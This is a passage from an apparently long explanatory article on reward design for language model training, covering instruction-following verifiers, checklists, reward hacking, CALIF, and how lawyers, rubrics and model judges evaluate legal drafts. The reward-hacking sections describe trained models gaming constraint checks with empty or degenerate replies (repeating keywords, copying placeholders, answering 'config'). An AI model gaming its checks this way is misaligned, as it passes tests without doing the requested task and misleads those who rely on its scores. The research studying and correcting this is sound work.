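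Training on a wider variety of constraints helps. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 more constraint types, combined them with IFEval's, and put several in each prompt. After reinforcement learning on these prompts, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Tülu 3 family improved from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training with at most three, even though neither benchmark has more than three in a prompt.

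### Code for some constraints, a model judge for others

In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested whether code and a model judge are good at checking different kinds of constraints. Each checker had to pick which of two answers followed an instruction better. The worse answer broke either only hard constraints or only soft ones. The model judge was QwQ-32B, which reasons at length before it answers.

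| Checker | Hard constraint broken | Soft constraint broken |
|---|---|---|
| Code for everything | 60.6% | 13.2% |
| Model judge for everything | 31.5% | 48.1% |
| Code for hard constraints, judge for soft ones | 61.3% | 48.1% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so the test presumably counts a tie as a failure. The division of labour is still clearly right, and the judge was particularly bad at assessing length and keywords.

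VerIF turns this division into a reward. Code gives 1 if the answer meets every hard constraint and 0 otherwise, the judge does the same for the soft constraints, and the reward is the average of the two scores. Peng and colleagues trained a Tülu 3 model on 22,000 instructions averaging 6.2 constraints each. Their tests included Multi-IF, which uses conversations of several turns, and CFBench, which covers a broad range of constraints.

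| Reward | IFEval | Multi-IF | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63 |
| Code for hard constraints, judge for soft ones | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72 |
| Judge for all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70 |
| Judge for soft constraints only | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73 |
| Code for hard constraints only | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59 |

Training on the hard constraints alone lowered the model's CFBench score. About 78% of the constraints in the training data were soft, so this reward didn't cover most of each instruction's requirements. Training with a judge that graded both kinds of constraint came within three points of the full method, even though the judge graded hard constraints poorly.

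The judge's quality mattered a good deal. When Qwen2.5 72B, a larger model that doesn't reason at length, replaced QwQ-32B, the IFEval score fell from 84.5 to 76.9. The two judges had differed by less than three points on the pairs with a broken soft constraint.

### Checklists compared with reward models

Users often leave requirements unstated, so code has nothing to check and a reward model has to guess what matters. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) proposes to turn each request into a list of yes/no questions. A model writes these lists, whereas specialised tasks may need rubrics from domain experts. The procedure is:

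1. Several small models of different sizes answer the request, which produces answers of varying quality.
2. A larger model lists the ways in which those answers could fail, turns them into questions, and gives each question a weight of up to 100.
3. A model judge scores each answer on each question 25 times, from 0 to 100, and the method takes the average. If code can settle the question, its verdict counts for half.
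4. The weighted average of these scores decides which of two answers the language model should prefer. Training uses only the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one question.

One request was to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish. A correct translation and a jumble of characters from several languages both scored 100 when the judge gave a single rating. With the checklist, the same judge gave them 95 and 0. The code also gave both answers 100, so it missed the failure that the judge detected with the checklist.

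The experiment compared four sources of preferences for training Qwen2.5 7B: checklists, two leading reward models (Skywork and ArmoRM), and the judge's single rating. The first three columns show results on instruction-following tests, and the last two show how often a model judge prefers the answers on more general requests.

| Source of preferences | IFEval (strict) | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
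|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.5 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 70.4 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Judge's single rating | 68.9 | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Checklist | 72.6 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

Training on Skywork's preferences produced the most popular answers but made the model worse at IFEval and FollowBench. The bakery's readers made the same trade-off when they chose A. The checklist was the only source that didn't lower any score. It raised the IFEval score by 2.3 points under loose scoring, but only negligibly under strict scoring.

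But the reward models were better at predicting which answer people prefer. On the difficult chat questions in RewardBench, Skywork picked the better answer 90% of the time and the checklist 81%. On safety questions the figures were 93% and 71%, so checklists can't replace safety training. These results are also a reason to be cautious about HyPER, the router that used RewardBench to decide which labels were worth paying people for.

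The model also learned to exploit the checklists. In early runs it sometimes wrote a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. The fix was to add a requirement to every list, with the maximum weight, that the answer address the request directly and suit its context. This requirement in effect brings back a small overall grade alongside the separate ones.

### Passing every check without answering

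Reward hacking is easier when the reward comes only from programs. Pyatkin and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model gained 19 points on IFBench, but its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. One prompt was a question about which price would maximise a flower shop's profit, with constraints that included at least 972 words and five uses of "interview". The model kept repeating the required keywords and never mentioned a price.

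Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDECORATOR*, found four common tricks of this kind: copying a placeholder instead of filling it in, writing dummy list entries, repeating a word to reach a count, and copying section markers with nothing between them. For example, a model asked for a blog title in double angle brackets might write only the word "title" in brackets. They wrote trap instructions that invite these tricks, and kept the traps out of the reward so that training couldn't teach the model to avoid detection.

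*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, October 2026) has the most thorough measurements and gives every answer two grades. Constraint satisfaction is the share of IFBench prompts on which the answer passes the programs that check the constraints, with loose scoring. Response quality is a model judge's rating, from 1 to 10, of how well the answer serves the request with its constraints removed.

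Leading models that satisfied more constraints tended to give lower-quality responses. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with a good explanation, which three judges rated 9.33 on average. When the same request also required exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which met the constraint and scored 2.00. According to Ai2 (2026), the institute that built IFBench, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis has included the benchmark in its Intelligence Index since 2025. Yoon and colleagues point out that the company uses only the constraint score, so it would give this reply full marks.

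Yoon and colleagues then trained five small models (1.7 to 8 billion parameters) on about 95,000 prompts with one to five constraints each. They compared a reward for constraints alone with their correction, CALIF. The table shows averages over the five models.

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction (out of 100) | Response quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.98 | 4.51 |
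| Constraints only | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

Quality fell in all five models when only the constraints counted. It fell most for constraints on individual words, and those answers also became much shorter. For example, one model replied "config" when asked to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times.

Some loss of quality may be unavoidable, since the judge ignores the constraints and a good answer with exactly five numbers may have to omit something useful. But this can't explain most of the decline. On prompts where the model already met the constraints before training, it still met them afterwards, but its answers were 1.26 points worse on average, a drop that the constraints didn't require.

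### A correction based on likelihood

CALIF stands for Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following. It starts from Bayes' rule, with x for the request, c for the constraints and y for the answer:

p(y | x, c) ∝ p(c | x, y) · p(y | x)

The first factor on the right is the probability that the answer meets the constraints, and a program that checks them can be used in its place. The second is the probability of the answer given the request alone, which a constraint-only reward leaves out. CALIF estimates it by averaging the log-probabilities that the original model assigns to the tokens in the answer. "Config" is a very improbable reply to a request for an explanation, so it scores low.

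Before training starts, the original model writes one answer to the request with its constraints and one without them. The scores of these two answers, ℓ₀ and ℓ₁, set the limits for a new answer:

- Below ℓ₀, the answer earns the share of constraints it meets.
- Between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁, it earns the same share plus 0.1, provided it meets at least one constraint.
- Above ℓ₁, it earns nothing.

Suppose the limits are −1.5 and −0.9, and three answers meet every constraint. An answer that scores −5 earns 1.0, one that scores −1.2 earns 1.1, and one that scores −0.7 earns 0. Without the zero, a model could raise its score by writing extremely predictable text. The ablations for the smallest model show why both limits matter.

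| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 22.2 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Constraints only | 41.4 | 2.16 | 152 |
| CALIF | 28.8 | 4.01 | 550 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.0 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.7 | 3.51 | 780 |
| Bonus that rises with likelihood | 36.8 | 1.91 | 1,677 |

The bonus that simply rises with likelihood replaced very short answers with long, repetitive ones, and quality was even lower than with constraints alone.

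No prompt has more than five constraints, so each is worth at least 0.2 and the bonus of 0.1 cannot make up for breaking one. Below the upper limit, CALIF therefore ranks answers by constraints first and likelihood second. The bonus can still have a large effect, because the advantage formula divides by the spread of the rewards. If eight answers all meet the constraints and four earn the bonus, those four get an advantage of about +1 and the others about −1, whether the bonus is 0.1 or 0.001. This may be why CALIF preserved quality at every bonus size Yoon and colleagues tried, from 0.001 to 1.

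CALIF preserves quality well but loses more than half of the improvement in constraint satisfaction. Some of that improvement was worthless because it came from replies like "config", but nobody has measured how much. Models trained with CALIF outperformed their starting versions in 40 of 45 comparisons on three other benchmarks, which also cover softer requirements, while models trained on constraints alone did so in only 14.

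Its main weakness is that likelihood measures how typical an answer is, not whether it is right. If the original model often makes a certain mistake, an answer with that mistake is likely and can earn the bonus. A model judge could in principle notice the mistake. When Yoon and colleagues instead gave the bonus for a good rating from a larger model judge, quality was slightly higher than with CALIF on both models they tested (5.43 against 5.23, and 5.32 against 4.95), but constraint satisfaction was two to three points lower. The judge used the same rating instructions as the final evaluation, which probably helped the quality scores of this version.

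### Rules that combine the grades

Pyatkin and colleagues combined the grades differently, counting their reward model's score only if the answer met at least one constraint. The answer then gained 1 point if the score was above a threshold and lost 0.5 if it wasn't.

| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Constraints only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
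| Constraints and reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

This rule avoided most of the loss on AlpacaEval 2 but kept only about a quarter of the gain on IFBench. One reason may be that a response earns 1.5 points for scoring well on the reward model and only 1 point for each constraint it meets.

Guo and colleagues use a stricter rule, which gives a reward of 1 only if the answer passes every constraint check and a model judges that it fulfils the intent of the request. The intent check reduced how often the model used a trick on trap instructions, from 14.5% to 7.6%. With the full method, a 32-billion-parameter model improved from 79.5% to 87.4% on IFEval, and its average on 12 general benchmarks barely changed.

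In *G3PO*, Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026) rank all the answers to a prompt by correctness first and use a preference score only to order answers with the same verdict. The top answer gets an advantage of +2, the bottom −2, and the rest are evenly spaced between them. They tested this on mathematics, with a preference score from a model that rates the steps of a solution. Average accuracy was 42.1%, compared with 37.4% for ordinary training on correctness alone and 39.5% for the best of three weighted sums. In a run three times as long, the preference score kept rising and answers grew longer, but accuracy fell by 0.5 points, compared with 1.6 points for an equal-weight sum.

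These rules give different results for the bakery's answers. The table applies Pyatkin and colleagues' rule with assumed values of one point per constraint and 0.5 for the preference threshold. It applies Guo and colleagues' rule on the assumption that answer B passes the intent check and answer C fails.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints plus a bonus or penalty (Pyatkin and colleagues) | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
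| Constraints and intent must both pass (Guo and colleagues) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Correctness first, then preference (Pronesti and colleagues) | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| Preference × share of constraints met | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

All of these rules rank B first or tied for first, but they differ on A and C. Pyatkin and colleagues' rule is sensitive to its threshold. If the threshold were 0.7, B would lose half a point instead of gaining one, and A would rank first.

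Multiplication works better if the constraint factor is 1 for an answer that passes every check and 0 otherwise, since A then earns nothing. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) multiplied a verifier's reward by a second score that could detect hacked solutions. On a number puzzle, adding the two instead still gave hacked solutions some reward, because the verifier had wrongly accepted them. On a bug-fixing task, the two methods performed about equally well.

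Under an all-or-nothing rule, a model learns nothing from a prompt with six constraints if no attempt meets all six. In *Instructions are all you need* (2025), a reward averaged over single constraints trained a model better than a reward that required all of them, although the all-or-nothing judge agreed more closely with human preferences. The two rewards came from different models, so partial credit may not fully explain the difference in training results. Ranking has a related problem when every attempt fails the verifier, because the preference score alone then decides what the model learns.

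*Beyond Rubrics* (2026) includes a rule for model judges that partly avoids this. A single violation can disqualify an answer if a compliant alternative exists. A would lose to B under this rule, but if every answer contained an exclamation mark, the judge could still prefer the most useful answer.

### When to combine the grades

In evaluation, it is better to report the grades for instruction-following and overall preference separately. A combined score of 0.6 could describe a useful answer that doesn't follow an instruction or a useless one that does, and a developer would need to fix them differently.

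Training should combine the instruction and preference grades whenever an answer can meet its constraints without completing the task, as is possible with nearly every open-ended request. The evidence for combining them is strong. Quality fell in all five of Yoon and colleagues' models, and Pyatkin and colleagues saw the same in theirs. Constraints alone are enough only when they define the whole task, such as converting a date to another format.

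There is less evidence about which rule to use. Pronesti and colleagues tested theirs on mathematics and medicine, not on instruction following, and the mathematics results come from a single run. A wrong answer in mathematics is nearly worthless, so it makes sense to rank every right answer above it. The same is true of breaking a constraint when that makes the answer unusable, such as a word limit for a printed space. The developer can require such constraints first and also set a minimum for quality, so that "3 May" gets no credit. If the user could easily fix the violation, a weighted sum makes more sense, with the weight reflecting how much trouble the fix would be. When the model rarely meets every constraint, partial credit gives it something to learn from.

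Giving constraints strict priority requires reliable checks, because an error in the constraint grade passes directly into the reward. If a program wrongly rejects the bold postscript in a good email, that email will rank below every email the program accepts. Strict priority therefore suits constraints that code can check exactly, while a judge's verdict on tone should count for less.

The quality grade also has to come from an evaluator who can detect what the model gives up to meet the constraints. Almost anyone can see that "config" doesn't explain a piece of code. But if a model drops the liability cap to fit a contract into a page limit, the contract could still pass a program's checks, get a good likelihood score and satisfy a lay reader, so a lawyer has to grade its quality.

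## Legal drafting: what expert review adds

Even when a contract needs a lawyer, the lawyer doesn't have to check everything in it. Suppose a supplier wants an indemnity clause revised in its favour. The current clause makes the supplier cover the customer's losses up to £1 million.

| Question about the redraft | Who can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the contract define every capitalised term in the clause? | A program |
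| Does the "clause 9.2" it refers to exist? | A program |
| Does the statute it cites exist, and does the quotation match? | A program with access to the statute |
| Does clause 9.2 do what this clause needs it to do? | A lawyer |
| Would a court enforce the new exclusions? | A lawyer |
| Is the customer likely to accept them? | A lawyer who negotiates such contracts |
| Could the supplier survive a £1 million claim? | The client |
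| Would the supplier rather lose the deal than accept a higher cap? | The client |

What counts as an error can depend on the client. Losing the liability cap is a serious defect for the supplier, but a customer might have requested the revision to remove it. A lawyer who doesn't know which side the client is on can judge how clear two redrafts are, but not which is better.

Lawyers reviewing a draft need to know the client's priorities as well as which side the client is on. A redraft that excludes liability for almost every loss has terms that favour the supplier, but a court may refuse to enforce it, and the customer may reject it or demand a lower price. A lawyer can estimate these risks, but the client has to decide which to take. If the prompt doesn't state the client's priorities, lawyers may assume different ones and vote differently.

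### What a program can check

Cross-references are the easiest part of a legal draft to check. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) linked 4,467 South Korean fire safety provisions by following hyperlinks in the official text and searching for phrases such as "the preceding Article". These links matter because one provision often depends on another. For example, the rule for deciding whether a storey counts as windowless uses its floor area, which a separate decree explains how to calculate. A program can confirm that a cited provision exists, but it can't easily check whether the drafter cited the right one. A draft might cite clause 9.2, which exists but concerns delivery dates, when the drafter meant a different clause.

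Citations are harder to check. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in excerpts from American appeal briefs (written arguments to a court) and gave language models tools to look up the cited cases. GPT-5 found 95% of the altered quotations, 83% of the misstated rulings and 53% of the wrong page numbers, but only 41% of the passages it flagged contained an error. Claude Opus 4.8, running in a different system, found only 63% of the errors, but 76% of its flags were correct.

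Some false alarms came from poor access to sources rather than poor reading. The test included 132 genuine citations that a free case database lacked, and GPT-5 flagged 25% of them, compared with 66% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Page numbers are often available only in commercial databases, so the same checker could perform much better with a subscription.

Looking up a case shows whether it exists, but someone has to read it to judge whether it supports the argument. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), American public defenders say misleading summaries and inaccurate interpretations are harder to spot than obvious citation errors. One had found that legal research tools often cite real cases for principles those cases don't establish.

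### Why winning in court doesn't measure drafting

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *JudgmentBench* why rewarding whatever wins in court is a poor substitute for expert judgement, even for briefs. A strong brief can lose because of bad facts or the judge's preferences, and a weak one can win because the law clearly favours its side. An evaluator who predicts winners well may be good at assessing facts and judges rather than writing.

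The problem is worse for contracts because most clauses never reach a court, and a clear clause may prevent the dispute that would have tested it. Suppose one contract in 100 leads to a court case about its indemnity clause, and a better draft raises the supplier's chance of winning from 50% to 60%. A study would need about 385 court cases per draft to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. That would require about 38,500 contracts with each draft and years of waiting.

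### Lay readers and legal advice

Lay readers can give feedback much sooner, but they may reward advice for the wrong reasons. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) collected answers from ChatGPT-4o and three British lawyers to 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law. UK residents then rated how confident they would feel acting on each answer, from 1 to 9.

| Experiment | Participants | Told who wrote the advice? | ChatGPT-4o | Lawyers |
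|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | No | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| First | 50 | Yes | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Second | 78 | No | 7.08 | 6.82 |

Participants who didn't know the source preferred the model's advice in both experiments, though by half a point or less. The difference among those who did know could have been due to chance. In a third experiment, 110 people tried to tell the two sources apart. They rated a lawyer's answer as more lawyer-like than a model's 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

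The lawyers' answers averaged 170 words and the model's 124, so readers weren't simply rewarding length. The model's answers scored as harder to read. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that readers may have mistaken complexity for quality, but didn't test this.

They also didn't check which advice was correct, so the study can't show that people preferred worse advice. But the choice could matter a great deal. One person asked about a metal fence after the council had refused permission for it and insisted on timber. ChatGPT-4o advised complying with the council. The lawyer explained that a fence within the height rules needs no permission and can be any material or colour, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. A reader without legal training has little basis for choosing between these answers. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), which examines Reddit users' accounts of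 AI legal advice, found that these users rarely checked the advice systematically.

### How often reviewers catch legal errors

Fluent legal text can mislead even experts, at least at first. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes language models attempting the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. Their written judgments initially seemed legally valid to the expert jury, but on closer evaluation, none was consistent, logically sound and grounded in the right provisions.

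There is reason to measure how often lawyers catch AI errors in ordinary work. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, argues that existing studies of legal AI measure how often particular tools fail, but not how likely reviewers are to notice. Williams cites a database of more than 2,200 incidents of AI fabrication in legal proceedings, and Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* blames such filings on people who trust the output instead of checking it. Each fake citation that a lawyer files is a miss, but court records can't give a miss rate because nobody knows how many others lawyers caught before filing.

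Williams also argues that review can't reveal an omission even in principle, because the text contains no sign of what is missing and a reviewer would have to redo the work to find it. This goes too far for a redraft, since comparing it with the original will reveal a deleted cap. The argument is stronger for a protection that neither version contains, such as a deadline for making claims. A lawyer who has seen many such clauses may still notice that it is missing, but a lay reader almost certainly won't.

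The closest measurement of error detection comes from a study of court filings. In the United States, a creditor can ask for a default judgment when the person it sues doesn't respond, and the court should first check that the paperwork is in order. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, had 66 law students check real debt cases from Los Angeles against a list of requirements, with up to ten minutes per case. Some of the students also saw an AI system's recommendations, with links to the evidence. The published figures imply these error rates:

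| Requirement | Defects | Misses without AI | Misses with AI | False alarms without AI | False alarms with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment | 32 | 9% | 3% | 24% | 13% |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 32% | 37% | 14% | 5% |
| Request matches the complaint | 18 | 39% | 6% | 7% | 10% |
| Balance owed | 14 | 21% | 14% | 14% | 5% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 6 | 50% | 50% | 11% | 6% |

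Miss rates for the same students ranged from 9% to 50%, so a single competence score would hide most of the important differences. AI help reduced false alarms on four of the five requirements but clearly reduced misses on only one. The students caught most of the AI's mistakes, but they sometimes accepted one that students working alone would have avoided.

These were students looking for defects in creditors' filings, so the rates may not carry over to lawyers who review AI drafts. The study also offers some evidence on professional review by the court's attorneys, who have about four minutes per case to verify more than a dozen requirements. In a random sample of 92 requests, Worledge and colleagues found six with defects serious enough to rule out judgment, and the court had granted all six.

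### Comparisons and rubrics from 51 lawyers

If lawyers do have time, a developer still has to decide what to ask them. Yang and colleagues tested the two usual options, comparisons and rubrics, on 30 tasks that the legal AI company Harvey had designed to resemble work at large law firms. One task was to make the indemnification clause in a warrant agreement more favourable to the client. (A warrant gives its holder the right to buy shares at a set price.) The experiment worked as follows:

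1. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 50 versions at each of three quality levels. Its instructions asked for excellent, good or intermediate work on six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance.
2. For each task, a lawyer received one version from each level. The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. Eleven worked at large law firms, and a data company recruited the rest.
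3. The lawyers alternated between two methods. On one task they compared the three possible pairs of outputs, and on the next they scored each output with a rubric that legal experts had written for that task.
4. The researchers measured how well each method recovered the intended order of the three levels.

| Measure | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
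| Share of pairs in the intended order (win rate) | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

With three levels, the rank correlation is 1 for the intended order, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels swap, and −1 for the reverse order. A 67% win rate can produce a correlation of 0.908 because the correlation uses pooled judgements. The lawyers made about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels on each task. If 17 people vote independently and each is right 66.9% of the time, the majority is right about 93% of the time.

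Pooling helped the rubrics much less, because everyone who scored a task used the same criteria. If those criteria don't distinguish good work from excellent work, adding more lawyers won't help. On about three-quarters of the criteria, the better and worse outputs earned equal points. Excellent outputs scored higher than intermediate ones on 14% of criteria and lower on 11%.

In the five rubrics the researchers examined closely, the criteria that matched the six qualities mostly concerned completeness. A grader using such a rubric might check whether the redraft contains an exclusion, but not whether the exclusion is well written. Better rubrics might therefore close some of the gap, and benchmarks such as PRBench depend on experts being able to write them. Rubric scores are also easier to inspect than preferences.

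### How much of the preference was for length

The lawyers may have been responding partly to length. In 99.3% of the comparisons, the output with the higher intended quality was also the longer one. To test this, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again. The excellent output stayed the same, but the model rewrote the weaker one so that it was longer than the excellent one by about as many words as it had been shorter. The lawyers then preferred the excellent output 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

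A simple model separates the two influences. Suppose being longer adds L percentage points to the excellent output's win rate, being shorter subtracts the same amount, and all other differences add Q:

50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so about two-thirds of the original advantage over chance is associated with length. If the outputs were equally long, the lawyers would prefer the excellent one 57% of the time, and a majority vote of 17 lawyers would be right about 72% of the time instead of 93%. If the weaker output were longer, as in the second test, the majority would be right only about 30% of the time. Pooling votes would then make the wrong choice more likely, as it did when lay raters preferred a polished draft with a hidden defect.

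These estimates are rough, and the share of the advantage not associated with length could be anywhere from 6% to 57%. Some of the preference for length may also be sound, because a longer analysis can cover more risks and the rewriting may have improved the weaker outputs. But lawyers probably didn't read everything before choosing. At 250 words a minute, a lawyer can read about 480 words in 1.9 minutes, and in half of the original pairs the difference in length alone was about 600 words or more. Each output appeared in two pairs, so a lawyer didn't have to read it from scratch each time, but that doesn't save enough time for a careful reading.

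### Quality that a prompt defines

The intended order records only what the researchers asked the model to do, so it isn't an independent measure of quality. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience found the resulting differences realistic. But the researchers didn't plant legal errors, so the experiment can't measure a miss rate, and an "excellent" redraft could still contain an exclusion that no court would enforce.

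The excellent outputs may have had more faults than the intermediate ones. When GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics, it deducted an average of 3.0 points from excellent outputs for problems such as invented or irrelevant material, compared with 1.9 from intermediate ones. Longer outputs have more room for such problems, and GPT-5.4 may have been wrong about some of them. Removing the deductions made little difference to the lawyers' own rubric results.

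Lawyers with up to seven years' experience preferred the intended output about 74% of the time, compared with 56% for those with at least 20 years' experience and 89% for Claude Opus 4.8. One explanation is that the intended order is correct, which would make junior lawyers better judges than senior ones and a language model better than both. Another is that the senior lawyers are correct, and asking a model for excellent work often just produces longer work. Neither explanation is well supported, because the most senior group had only seven lawyers and Claude Opus 4.8 may have similar preferences to the earlier Claude model that wrote the outputs.

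### Reward models for legal work

Developers can't involve a lawyer in every training loop, so reward models and model judges have to make most of these comparisons. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they do this with 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks. About 30 models wrote the answers. Annotators with legal knowledge prepared rubrics from a reference answer for each task, and fixed rules or a language model then scored the answers.

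The researchers kept a pair only if the better answer was in the top half and scored at least 10% higher than the other, and if a human reviewer agreed that it was better. The table shows how often some of the models picked that answer; guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Model | Overall | Knowledge | Understanding | Analysis | Decision | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87% | 92% | 81% | 87% | 88% | 83% |
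| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 93% | 79% | 88% | 73% | 82% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B (a reward model) | 78% | 77% | 71% | 84% | 80% | 73% |
| Qwen3 8B | 76% | 76% | 69% | 80% | 77% | 71% |
| LegalOne 8B (specialised in law) | 75% | 84% | 66% | 80% | 74% | 55% |

Knowledge tasks include reciting statutes, understanding tasks include extracting a timeline from case documents, and decision tasks include predicting sentences. Writing tasks, such as drafting an indictment, are the closest to the indemnity clause. LegalOne, the law-specialised model, beat the general Qwen3 model of the same size on knowledge but was barely better than chance on writing. Its writing score is based on only 124 pairs and could be off by several points, but the 16-point gap is too large to ignore. Knowing the law and judging a legal document are evidently different skills, at least for models of this size.

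Training on legal preferences didn't reliably help either. Huang and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3 8B on about 39,000 preference pairs. Overall accuracy rose from 76% to 79% for the version that wrote out its judgement and fell to 73% for the version that gave only a score.

Reference answers helped more, raising overall accuracy for all five models tested, including from 87% to 92% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 78% to 86% for Qwen3 14B. On writing, they helped three models but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 69% to 65% and Kimi K2.5's from 72% to 67%. Two good indictments can differ in structure and emphasis, so a judge that looks for similarity to the reference may reject a sound alternative. Part of the overall gain may be circular, because the rubrics behind the labels came from the same reference answers, which therefore give the judge information about the labeling criteria.

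The filtering limits what we can conclude from these accuracies. The researchers kept only pairs on which the human and automatic judgements agreed. This removed many bad labels, but also every pair where a person noticed something that the automatic scoring had missed, and those pairs would be the best evidence of what expert review adds. Suppose people and automatic scores had agreed on 80 of every 100 candidate pairs. A model that is correct on 87% of those 80 would agree with the people on about 70. It could agree with them on anywhere from none to all of the other 20, so its agreement across all 100 could be anywhere from about 70% to 90%.

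When people rejudged 5% of the remaining pairs without seeing the earlier verdicts, they agreed with each other, and with the automatic verdicts, about 80% of the time. The ranking of models still seems useful, since ten reward models ranked in nearly the same order when each chose the best of four answers on two other Chinese legal benchmarks.

### Whether a lawyer's preference can serve as ground truth

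The best argument for using lawyers' preferences is that their pooled judgements were informative. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, those judgements recovered most of the intended order, and removing any one lawyer barely changed the win rate. Some of the advantage probably remains after accounting for length. The alternatives are also poor, since court outcomes are rare and confounded, and lay readers' confidence in legal advice hasn't been linked to its accuracy.

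A single lawyer's preference is much weaker evidence. In 66.2% of cases, a lawyer agreed with the majority of the others who had judged the same task and levels. Any two of them favoured the same level only 55.3% of the time, about the rate expected if each independently favoured the better level 66.9% of the time. They generally saw different versions of the outputs, so some of the disagreement may reflect differences between versions.

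In the log-odds vote, a lawyer who is right 66.9% of the time has a weight of 0.70, compared with 2.20 for the expert in the earlier examples. For a lawyer who is right 57% of the time on drafts of equal length, the weight is only 0.28. Being right here means agreeing with the intended order, so these figures may underrate lawyers who had good reasons to disagree with it. But the earlier examples can't justify giving every lawyer's preference several times the weight of a lay rater's. Neither benchmark isolates drafts with a defect that only a lawyer would recognise, where the case for using a lawyer is strongest.

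For the indemnity clause, a lawyer's objections are probably more valuable than the lawyer's preference between redrafts. Two lawyers may disagree about which redraft is better, but if one points out that the cap is missing, the other can confirm it in seconds. A developer could state the supplier's priorities in the prompt, have a program check the references, and ask the lawyer to mark each defect and the wording that causes it. A second lawyer would confirm the serious defects. The developer would then use preferences only to choose between drafts without serious defects, ideally of similar length.

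Expert review takes longer than a two-minute comparison, so the developer should first find out whether the lawyers detect enough defects to justify the extra time. It could test them on drafts with planted errors, such as a deleted cap, a cross-reference to the wrong clause and an unenforceable exclusion. Their miss and false alarm rates for each kind of defect would show which objections to trust and how much to rely on one lawyer's finding of no defects.

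## Expert criteria applied by model graders

A lawyer's notes on one redraft don't carry over to the next, and training produces too many drafts for a lawyer to read. With 20,000 prompts and 16 answers to each, an expert who spent ten minutes per answer would need more than 53,000 hours. Experts can instead write one rubric per prompt, listing what a good answer should contain, and a model judge can apply it to every answer. At half an hour per rubric, this would take 10,000 hours, and the developer could reuse the rubrics in later training runs.

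### From criteria to a reward

The usual reward is the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets:

reward = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 otherwise.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) includes a medical question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq) for full correction, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly can cause harm. Suppose answer A works through the formula and recommends all 780 mEq, while answer B simply recommends 150 and explains why. The table uses the experiment's weights and slightly shortened criteria.

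| Criterion | Weight | A (780 mEq) | B (150 mEq) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | met | unmet |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | unmet | met |
| Explains why to correct only part at first | 0.7 | unmet | met |
| Shows the steps to 780, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | half met | unmet |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | met | unmet |
| Says the acidosis is severe and calls for caution | 0.3 | half met | unmet |
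| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | unmet | met |
| **Reward from a strict judge** | | **0.32** | **0.49** |
| **Reward if half met counts as met** | | **0.51** | **0.49** |

With a lenient judge, training would push the model towards the answer with the wrong dose.

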